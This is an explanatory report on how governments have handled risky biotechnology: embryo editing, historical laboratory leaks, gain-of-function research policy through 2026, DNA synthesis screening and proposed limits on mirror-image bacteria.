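The case for delaying embryo editing is stronger because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Editing would help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, put this at fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, so waiting ten years would affect fewer than 120 American births. More couples would be affected elsewhere, including perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa whose children would all have sickle-cell disease. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, restate the case for the moratorium for three reasons, which are the lack of medical need, unproven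 safety and unresolved ethical questions.

Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises an embryo-editing company called Preventive, thinks editing should first be used in these rare cases. If it proved safe, she would also consider it for women who produce only a few embryos, which would make the benefits much larger. Others are mainly interested in enhancement. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry told investors and scientists that medical need was too small to justify the technology and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Intelligence depends on so many genes that experts doubt editing could raise it much.

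Companies have started working on embryo editing while the debate continues. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new company, Manhattan Project, wanted to edit embryos openly and "with good intentions." The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie immediately started another, Origin Genomics, which was testing its technique on cells in September (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Berry thought that with enough money somebody could implant an edited embryo within one to two years. The three organisations behind the moratorium expect the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade.

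American law restricts embryo editing less than it appears to. A passage of about 100 words in the federal budget forbids the FDA to consider trials with edited embryos, and Congress has to renew it every year. Origin Genomics has promised to follow all applicable rules. But in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie points to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal ban. Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, where the budget rule does not apply.

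## Laboratory escapes and research that makes pathogens more dangerous

An edited embryo mainly puts one child at risk, but a virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread to people who had no say in the research and may never learn where it came from. The deadliest known case is probably an influenza virus that returned in 1977 after disappearing for twenty years. It had spread around the world before most experts suspected human error, and they took about thirty years to agree that this was the cause.

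### The influenza of 1977

A type of influenza called H1N1 circulated among people until 1957, when a new type replaced it. H1N1 reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union later that year and then spread worldwide. Most people who fell ill were under about 21, because older people had been exposed to H1N1 before 1957 and still had some immunity.

The main evidence that the 1977 virus came out of storage is genetic. The virus was almost identical to samples from 1950, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*. Influenza mutates as it spreads, and 27 years of circulation would normally have left hundreds of changes, so the virus had almost certainly spent most of those years in a freezer.

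Researchers still disagree about how the H1N1 virus got out. It may have infected a laboratory worker by accident. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, lean towards a mishap during vaccine work, because many of the samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, as weakened strains for live vaccines do. Interest in such vaccines had risen after a swine-type H1N1 broke out at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base, in 1976. In 2004 the virologist Peter Palese passed on a Chinese colleague's account that a vaccine trial had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. If that account is right, tighter laboratory containment would not have prevented the outbreak, because the researchers took the virus out on purpose.

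The natural explanations have little support. In 2006 one team reported finding a similar virus in Siberian lakes, which suggested that birds and ice might have preserved the virus. Two years later other researchers showed that the lake virus had come from a laboratory too.

Estimates of the death toll vary widely, and the usual figure of about 700,000 rests on weak evidence. Another type of influenza, H3N2, was circulating at the same time and probably caused some of the excess deaths, since most were among older people, who had the best protection against H1N1. Even 70,000 deaths would exceed the combined toll of all other known laboratory escapes, leaving COVID-19 aside.

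In April 1976, experts at a WHO meeting urged "extreme caution" in developing live vaccines from the Fort Dix strain, because the vaccine viruses might spread to people or animals without immunity. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* explains that they were responding to reports that several investigators planned such vaccines. When H1N1 returned thirteen months later, it was a different strain, but the hazard was the one the experts had described.

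Researchers published the genetic match with the 1950 virus in 1978. Pielke recounts in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate* that the WHO had already ruled out a laboratory leak by then, and that in 1979 it suggested the virus might have come from chickens. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and Western scientists avoided the subject to preserve cooperation during the Cold War. Dhawan and colleagues write that the laboratory-release explanation became widely accepted in 2009–10.

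No government is known to have adopted a binding rule because of the 1977 virus. In 2005, test kits sent to laboratories in 18 countries accidentally included H2N2, a type of influenza that had not circulated since 1968. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and no outbreak followed.

### Sverdlovsk and Birmingham

In April 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew spores over the district downwind. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses estimated about 105 deaths. Nobody can check either figure because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat and had more than 100 stray dogs and other animals killed.

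The American government suspected a weapons accident within a year but could not prove it. Some Western scientists found the meat story plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a campaigner against biological weapons. The danger was therefore salient to one rival government long before most experts or the Soviet public accepted it. The Soviet weapons programme continued throughout the 1980s. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city, and in 1994 they published a map showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

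In Birmingham, England, a single death led to a much faster response. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory at the university, fell ill in August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case of the disease. Doctors diagnosed her within two weeks, and health officials vaccinated or isolated hundreds of her contacts. The only other person to catch the disease was her mother, who survived. Parker died on 11 September, a few days after the head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, had killed himself.

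A government inquiry finished within months. From 1981, British law required laboratories to notify the safety regulator before they handled the most dangerous pathogens. The WHO was already trying to reduce the number of laboratories with smallpox stocks, and Parker's death made governments more willing to give up theirs. By 1984, only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, officially still had the virus.

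The Birmingham smallpox outbreak was more instructive than the Sverdlovsk leak, though the leak killed far more people. No one else in Britain had smallpox, so there was no innocent explanation to argue about, even though investigators never settled how the virus travelled between floors. They could also question the staff and publish their findings.

The response looks slower if we count from the earlier warnings. A photographer in the same building had probably caught a milder form of smallpox in 1966. In 1973 an infected laboratory worker in London passed the disease to two hospital visitors, who both died. Officials responded mainly with voluntary arrangements.

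Health workers have contained other escapes in time. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, six people at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus. The scientist in Taipei, in a hurry to travel, cleaned up a spill without proper protection and then flew to a conference. In Beijing the infection spread beyond the laboratory and killed a student's mother before officials stopped it by quarantining more than 700 people. SARS was comparatively easy to trace because people rarely carried it without symptoms.

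Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Infections reached the community in 56 of them, and people died in 29. The list probably omits many small accidents and perhaps some large ones, because institutions have good reason not to report them. Dhawan and colleagues examined seven cases closely and found that safety problems had often been known beforehand. People at Pirbright, a research site in southern England, knew that its drains were damaged before foot-and-mouth virus leaked from them in 2007 and reached nearby farms, at an estimated cost of £200 million.

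### A difference of degree

The 1977 virus was dangerous because it could already spread between people and few young people were immune. Since 2011 the main debate has been about experiments that could give a pathogen abilities it lacks in nature.

People call research that makes pathogens more dangerous "gain-of-function research", but the name is too broad. It covers any experiment that gives an organism a new property, including engineering bacteria to make human insulin, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, calls it "a terrible, terrible term" in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024). The dispute is only about experiments that might make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading.

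Even that narrower group has no agreed boundary. If an experiment makes a virus spread better between animals, the danger depends on how much better it spreads, whether it would also spread better between people, how many people are immune and how ill it makes them. These are all matters of degree, and scientists often don't know the answers until they have done the experiment. Viruses can also change when researchers grow them for other purposes.

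Two 2011 studies of H5N1 bird flu were far enough along this scale to alarm almost everyone. About 60 percent of people with confirmed infections had died, but nearly all of those infected had caught the virus from birds. The true death rate is probably lower, because mild cases go uncounted. Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The US government had helped pay for the work. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, scientists had no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submitting them to a journal.

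### The disputed benefits and risks

Supporters of the research want to know which bird viruses might cause a pandemic. If scientists know which genetic changes help a virus spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in the wild and choose vaccines accordingly. Müller (2012), a critic, grants in *A Plea for Caution* that the ferret studies showed how the virus might come to spread among people, and that it need not become milder in the process. His objection was to keeping the resulting strains. Malcom and Urban, in *Virologists call for rational discourse on gain of function research*, report that more than 150 experts later signed a commentary defending the research and its value for human health.

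Others doubt that gain-of-function research has been useful in practice. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, argue that the expected benefits had yet to appear while the risks remained. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, later a leading critic, began to have doubts while preparing a lecture. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that a drug-resistant influenza virus had spread worldwide carrying a mutation that had crippled a common strain in the laboratory. The effect of a mutation can depend on the rest of the virus, so a list of warning signs from one strain may mislead people monitoring another.

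The two sides disagree even more about the chance of a disaster. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins started from the record of American high-containment laboratories, where there had been about one infection for every 500 laboratory-years. They assumed that such an infection had a 5 to 60 percent chance of spreading widely. This puts the yearly chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic at

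0.002 × 0.05 to 0.002 × 0.6, or roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent.

Many people would find it tolerable for one laboratory to do this for one year. If ten laboratories did it for ten years, the combined chance would be about 1 to 10 percent. No single laboratory or year would mark when the risk became too high.

Fouchier replied that average laboratories were the wrong comparison. He accounted for his own laboratory's sealed facilities, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and quarantine plans, and calculated that a pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million.

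Much of that gap depends on whether safeguards fail independently. If each of five safeguards fails one time in a hundred and the failures are unrelated, all five fail together one time in ten billion. But one tired or hurried person can defeat several safeguards in an afternoon, as the scientist in Taipei did, so Fouchier's figure is hard to believe. The critics' figure also has weaknesses, since it comes from work with other pathogens, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread well between people.

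The US government commissioned a study of more than 1,000 pages to help settle the debate over this research. The study compared the risks of different experiments but gave no overall probability, because the records of laboratory accidents were too poor. Better reporting of accidents would have been useful whichever side was right.

### What moved American policy

Most steps in American policy had several causes, so the last column of this table involves some judgement.

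| Date | Step | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Influenza researchers voluntarily pause the riskiest bird-flu work | Argument |
| March 2012 | First federal policy on research that others could misuse | Argument |
| October 2014 | Government pauses funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Accidents |
| December 2017 | Funding resumes, with special review of the riskiest projects | Argument |
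| May 2024 | New policy extends review to more research | COVID-19 and the politics of its origin |
| May 2025 | Executive order suspends funding and demands stricter rules | Politics |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research | Politics |

In 2012, argument alone persuaded government advisers and scientists to act quickly. The government's biosecurity advisers recommended that the journals leave key details out of the two papers, and flu researchers around the world announced a 60-day pause only four months after the Malta conference. The advisers reversed their recommendation after the researchers revised the papers, according to *Dual-use decision making*. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, and researchers formally ended it in January 2013. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, they did not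 use the time to agree on a ranking of experiments by risk.

The next restriction followed three safety lapses at federal laboratories that came to light in the summer of 2014. In June, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had sent out samples it wrongly believed were dead. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH's campus, and some of the virus was still alive. The CDC then revealed that it had shipped a fairly harmless flu virus contaminated with H5N1.

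Nobody fell ill, and none of these accidents involved gain-of-function research. They worked as warning shots partly because critics already had a specific request. That July, a group that included Lipsitch called for a halt to creating new potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been properly assessed. In October the White House paused funding for roughly 20 projects, though officials soon let several resume.

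Three years of assessment and consultation followed. Imperiale and Casadevall (2016), in *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, expected the resulting advice to shape this research for years. Under the December 2017 framework, a committee at the health department reviewed proposals for research that could make a pathogen both highly contagious and highly deadly. It met in private and considered only a handful of projects in its first years.

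COVID-19 showed that the definition was too narrow. The disease killed a small share of the people it infected, but it infected so many that millions died. In a 2022 draft, the government's advisers proposed also reviewing work on pathogens with low fatality rates (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

### The unresolved origin of COVID-19

The first known cluster of COVID-19 appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with two major centres for coronavirus research. Many scientists think the virus passed to people from wild animals sold at the city's Huanan market. Many early cases had links to the market, and investigators found traces of the virus around stalls that sold wildlife. But infected people could have left those traces, some early patients had no known link to the market, and nobody has found the animal that passed the virus on.

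Others suspect that the pandemic began with research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related viruses. A worker might have caught a natural virus while collecting samples, a stored natural virus might have escaped, or an experiment might have altered a virus that then got out. Nobody has produced direct evidence of an infected worker or shown that the institute had the virus before the pandemic. Those who suspect the institute answer that China has not released the records that would settle the question.

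WHO missions in 2020 and 2021 judged a laboratory origin for COVID-19 highly unlikely. A later WHO advisory group found the most support for spread from animals, but could not exclude a laboratory accident because it had not received all the information it asked for. By early 2025, the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA leaned towards a research-related origin, the last two with low confidence, while several other American intelligence agencies leaned towards spread from animals.

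Uncertainty about the virus's origin also makes it hard to judge whether waiting worked for gain-of-function research. If the virus came from an experiment, governments had eight years to act after the Malta conference and introduced only a pause and a review process that covered few projects. Waiting would then have failed on an enormous scale. If the virus came from a market, gain-of-function research has caused no known serious harm, and the restrictions of the past few years are precautions.

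COVID-19 has caused more than seven million confirmed deaths, so someone who gives a laboratory origin only a 10 percent chance should count that as an expected 700,000 deaths, about the usual estimate for the 1977 influenza pandemic. This may justify spending a good deal on laboratory safety even without certainty about the origin, but it doesn't identify which research to restrict. Safer fieldwork would address an infection caught from a bat, and better containment would address the escape of a stored virus. Only the escape of an experimental virus would count directly against gain-of-function work.

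When investigators can't establish what caused an outbreak, governments can go decades without learning how to prevent another. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes spread among horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a strain that laboratories in Venezuela used for diagnostic tests, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped from a laboratory. They had to reconsider when a virus of the same kind returned between 2000 and 2003 in places far from any such laboratory. Governments still can't tell whether stricter laboratory safety or more vaccination of horses would have done more to prevent the epidemic.

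Countries have less reason to be open about human diseases than about animal ones. Dhawan and colleagues note that late reporting of foot-and-mouth disease can bring immediate trade bans, but the international rules for human outbreaks carry no tangible penalties. A government that hides a laboratory accident may also benefit from confusion about the cause, as the Soviet Union did for thirteen years.

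### The rules of 2024 to 2026

In the United States, suspicion about Wuhan affected policy although the facts were unresolved. The 2024 policy responded to both the pandemic and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy was narrower than an earlier proposal. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

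On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought its vague wording might stop useful, low-risk studies. Officials took more than fourteen months to write the new rules.

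The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes. They include making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread or able to infect new hosts, weakening vaccines or treatments against it, and recreating an extinct one. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work. The day after the announcement, a Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIH's infectious-disease institute, at a hearing that again drew attention to the research (Zdan, *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function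 Research*, 2026).

The policy sets a legal threshold for a danger that increases gradually, so applying it takes judgement. An experiment is banned if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences." The policy defines these consequences as an event with a "substantially negative outcome", which is close to circular. If an outcome is merely possible, an independent body reviews the project instead. Reviewers therefore have to decide when a possibility becomes a substantial risk, much as the old committees did, but a wrong decision now has more serious consequences.

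Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter control for over a decade, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible results "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and training instead.

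Some of the drawbacks of restricting this research are already visible. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that 40 projects that agencies halted in 2025 would stay on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, but it kills more than a million people a year. Even a modest delay to useful research could therefore lead to many more deaths.

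NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the halted projects must wait until the agency issues detailed guidance and the government sets up the new review body. The guidance was due by 17 November 2026, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still told institutions to watch for it. The first outright ban came almost fifteen years after the Malta conference, and scientists still did not know exactly what it covered.

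The ban also has large gaps. Institutions that take no federal money are strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow it, and according to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. Work done purely on computers is mostly exempt, though the White House plans to monitor AI's contributions to biology. Locking up old samples is also no longer enough, because scientists can now build some viruses from DNA they order.

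NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of Asilomar, with a policy that covers all biological hazards and places fewer requirements on low-risk research. Laboratories that handle dangerous natural viruses would come under the same system as those that alter viruses' genes. Neither the 1977 influenza escape nor the Birmingham smallpox escape required genetic engineering. Public comments closed in October, and the policy was still a draft in mid-November.

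## DNA synthesis: twenty years of voluntary screening

A scientist who wants to rebuild a virus from its published genome first needs the DNA, and most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies. The customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company builds the molecule chemically and mails it. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories doing ordinary research. But a digital sequence can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into a molecule, so the suppliers are well placed to check what people are making.

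In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the United States make screening compulsory and tie research funding to it. The government first tried to do so in 2024, and the current version of the rule takes full effect only in October 2027.

### Longer and cheaper DNA

Companies at first sold mostly short single strands called oligonucleotides. 王 (2026) recounts in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that they have since learned to make much longer sequences, which scientists can join into genes and even complete genomes of viruses and bacteria. The poliovirus genome is about 7,500 letters long and the smallpox genome about 185,000, so the number of viruses that somebody could build has grown gradually. Synthesis did not become dangerous at any particular length or price. Some laboratories now own benchtop machines that print DNA on the spot, so no supplier sees the order.

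Falling prices also make safeguards harder to afford. If an expert's review cost $50, it would add 5 percent to the cost of a $1,000 order but 50 percent to a $100 one. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that suppliers were struggling with this expense by about 2009.

Suppliers can screen both the order and the customer. To screen an order, they use software that compares the DNA with databases of sequences. The software also translates the DNA into protein in all six possible ways, since a cell can read each of the two strands from three starting points. If the closest match is a dangerous pathogen or toxin, an expert decides whether the order is worrying. False alarms are common because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives. To screen a customer, the supplier confirms who is buying, looks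 for warning signs and, if something seems wrong, asks what the DNA is for. Under American guidance, suppliers that still have doubts should contact the FBI.

### Poliovirus, smallpox and horsepox

In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported making poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. The synthetic virus killed human cells in the laboratory and paralysed or killed mice. Specialists were not surprised, because other scientists had shown in 1981 that DNA copied from poliovirus could produce infectious virus. Wimmer told the New York Times that the work was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing."

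At least one supplier, Blue Heron, had begun testing screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that suppliers screen every order and that the government license DNA synthesis machines. Congress acted only on the worst case, smallpox. A law of December 2004 made it a crime to synthesise the virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. But the law defined smallpox as any virus with more than 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that they might help commit a serious crime by filling an innocent order.

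In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian invented a company and ordered a 78-letter piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. The piece was less than a two-thousandth of the genome, and scientists had advised the reporter on how to keep it as harmless as possible. The article revealed that many suppliers screened only some of their orders or none at all.

That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common checks, partly because they wanted sensible regulation in place before anything bad happened. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended mandatory standards. It also asked Congress to repeal the 2004 smallpox law because of the faulty definition. A government working group that first met in 2007 preferred voluntary guidelines, which would be easier to update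 than a law and would need no new regulator.

The health department issued these guidelines in October 2010. By then suppliers had agreed among themselves on much of how to screen orders. In 2009 two large firms had proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a list of worrying sequences. Critics called it less effective than what many companies already did, and the firms dropped it within months. They then helped to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to have an expert review every worrying match. Some people in the industry thought the government's standard was lower than their own.

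In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers were following the guidance voluntarily. It pointed out that federally funded scientists bought a very large share of the DNA, so requiring them to use compliant suppliers would give the other suppliers a strong reason to screen. The government did not take up the idea for another eight years.

The Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues then built horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Their work became public in 2017, and they published it in January 2018. Experts had considered such viruses too large and complicated to build this way, so the synthesis of smallpox that Congress had imagined in 2004 was now much more plausible. The White House began a review of the 2010 guidance that year and the health department held several meetings, but the review then lapsed until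 August 2020. The revised guidance came out in 2023 and was still voluntary.

### The first binding rules

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI finally tied screening to research funding. Under the White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), agencies were to require their grantees, within 180 days, to buy only from suppliers that screened. The start date later slipped to 26 April 2025. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would at first have screened sequences of 200 letters or more, and from October 2026 those of 50 or more. Nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump's order on dangerous biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months.

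The new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, is stricter. Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify the screening systems. Approved suppliers must use a verified system to screen every order of 50 letters or more, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must block jobs that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

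Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. Drew Endy of Stanford called verified screening real progress but doubted NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, noted that the policy covers only newly sold benchtop machines and said vaccines and hospital preparedness also deserve more resources.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 between 2022 and early 2026. Most of the 18 were bills, letters, strategies and reports, so the count is a better measure of attention than of restriction. No attack or accident involving synthetic DNA prompted these actions. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the increase to COVID-19, fear of AI-assisted weapons, American intelligence about other countries' weapons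 programmes, and an industry that wanted rules. Companies that pay for screening compete with others that skip it, and a law requiring screening would remove that disadvantage. Business opposition, which helped delay limits on farm antibiotics, therefore explains little of the delay in requiring screening.

### What is binding in December 2026

| Place | State of the rules | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
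| United States | National policy of November 2026, phasing in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must buy from approved suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act of December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, if the law passes |
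| China | No national policy on screening | Nobody, though large suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC |

Besides the smallpox law, other older American laws require researchers to get government permission to hold DNA that can directly produce certain dangerous viruses, and exporters to get licences for some sequences. These laws can punish a person who obtains DNA illegally, but they don't require the supplier to screen orders.

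The largest gap in the American policy is that it doesn't cover private buyers, who account for an estimated quarter of the country's research on human pathogens. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening. A future president could also change the policy without asking Congress.

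A new law could fix both problems. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the commerce secretary to write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, signed an open letter asking legislators to make screening mandatory, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). By mid-November Congress had passed neither bill.

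An American law would also affect foreign suppliers, because they would have to screen in order to sell to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that it could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders. Many suppliers would remain outside it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

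### AI-designed proteins and a quick repair

Scientists can now use AI to redesign proteins, which makes screening harder. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested screening software on AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins and found that it missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated tools caught most of the redesigned sequences. The study was done entirely on computers, so it did not establish how many of the designs would have been harmful.

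Trial and error worked here under favorable conditions. Well-meaning researchers found the flaw and told the people who could fix it, and nobody was hurt. The repair was possible because two decades of mostly voluntary work had already produced screening software. But it helps only where suppliers screen orders and install the update. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect AI design to further strain software that checks for resemblance to known threats, so one repair is unlikely to be enough.

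### Was the light approach proportionate?

Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with synthesised DNA. Defenders of voluntary screening can reasonably explain this by pointing out that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen, and that turning DNA into a working virus takes practical skill that people can't easily learn from written instructions. The case against a binding rule was especially strong in 2010, when the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would be dangerous. Regulators would therefore have struggled to define what suppliers had to catch, and the 2004 smallpox law had already shown that a badly drafted definition could cause problems.

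The less comfortable explanation is that harmless demonstrations led officials to discount the danger. Each demonstration was a warning, but it could also reassure people. Skilled virologists had made poliovirus and horsepox, and a Guardian journalist had bought a useless scrap of smallpox DNA, so it was easy to conclude that terrorists were still far from making a virus. Making horsepox was a much larger technical step than buying the fragment, yet new guidance took more than five years to follow it, compared with a little over four after the Guardian article. Three episodes are too few to establish a trend, though, and attention rose after 2022, which is hard to reconcile with steadily growing indifference.

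The defence is weaker for the later years. Officials chose guidance in 2007 because it would be easy to update, then left it unchanged for thirteen years while the industry revised its own protocol twice. If most suppliers already screened voluntarily in 2015, a binding rule was less urgent, but the government could also have used one to reach the rest at very little cost to those already screening.

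Better evidence could help to decide between the two explanations:

- Government files might reveal why the 2018 review lapsed. If officials estimated the danger and found it small, their restraint was a judgement. If nobody made an estimate, it looks more like neglect.
- Suppliers' records could show how often they refused an order and whether the customer meant harm. The 2010 guidance advised keeping records for only eight years, so many of the early ones may be gone.
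- Undercover test orders would measure how well voluntary screening works. NIST plans to run such tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write for the funder Sentinel Bio and want 90 percent of suppliers to pass realistic tests by 2030. They also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are weak, so the public may see only the totals.
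- Laboratory studies can test how much skill the work requires. Chan and colleagues report that in controlled studies practical skill was still a substantial barrier, but they also cite an analysis that considers this barrier overstated.

If suppliers caught nearly all test orders and their records contained several real attempts, voluntary screening probably prevented attacks. If many suppliers missed the test orders, the absence of attacks would have to be due to attackers' lack of skill or interest. Governments would then have been lucky to avoid an attack for so long, and they would have little reason to rely on voluntary screening as attacks become easier to carry out.

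## Mirror life: stopping before a line that is hard to place

Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for pathogens that already exist. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked for limits on an organism that nobody yet knows how to make, a bacterium built entirely from mirror-image molecules. The scientists, some of whom had once hoped to build such a bacterium, feared that it could spread around the world and kill people, animals and plants.

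Mirror life seems to have a sharp danger threshold, unlike antibiotics and gain-of-function research, because a living mirror cell either exists or doesn't. The steps towards creating one are gradual, though, and many are useful in themselves. Scientists have agreed fairly easily that nobody should create a living mirror cell, but have found it much harder to agree on where to stop before that point.

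### Why handedness matters

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but one can't take the place of the other. Living things nearly always use only one form of each. Their DNA and RNA are "right-handed" and their proteins are "left-handed".

A mirror organism would reverse all of these molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that such an organism could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps, and every molecule would have to flip at once. Natural organisms have therefore never had to defend themselves against one.

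On its own, a mirror bacterium would work just as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied. The danger comes from how it would interact with other organisms, since much of biology depends on molecules fitting together. To make antibodies, for example, the body usually has to cut up a foreign protein and display the pieces to immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They might not need special adaptation to a host, so a single strain could threaten people, livestock and crops.

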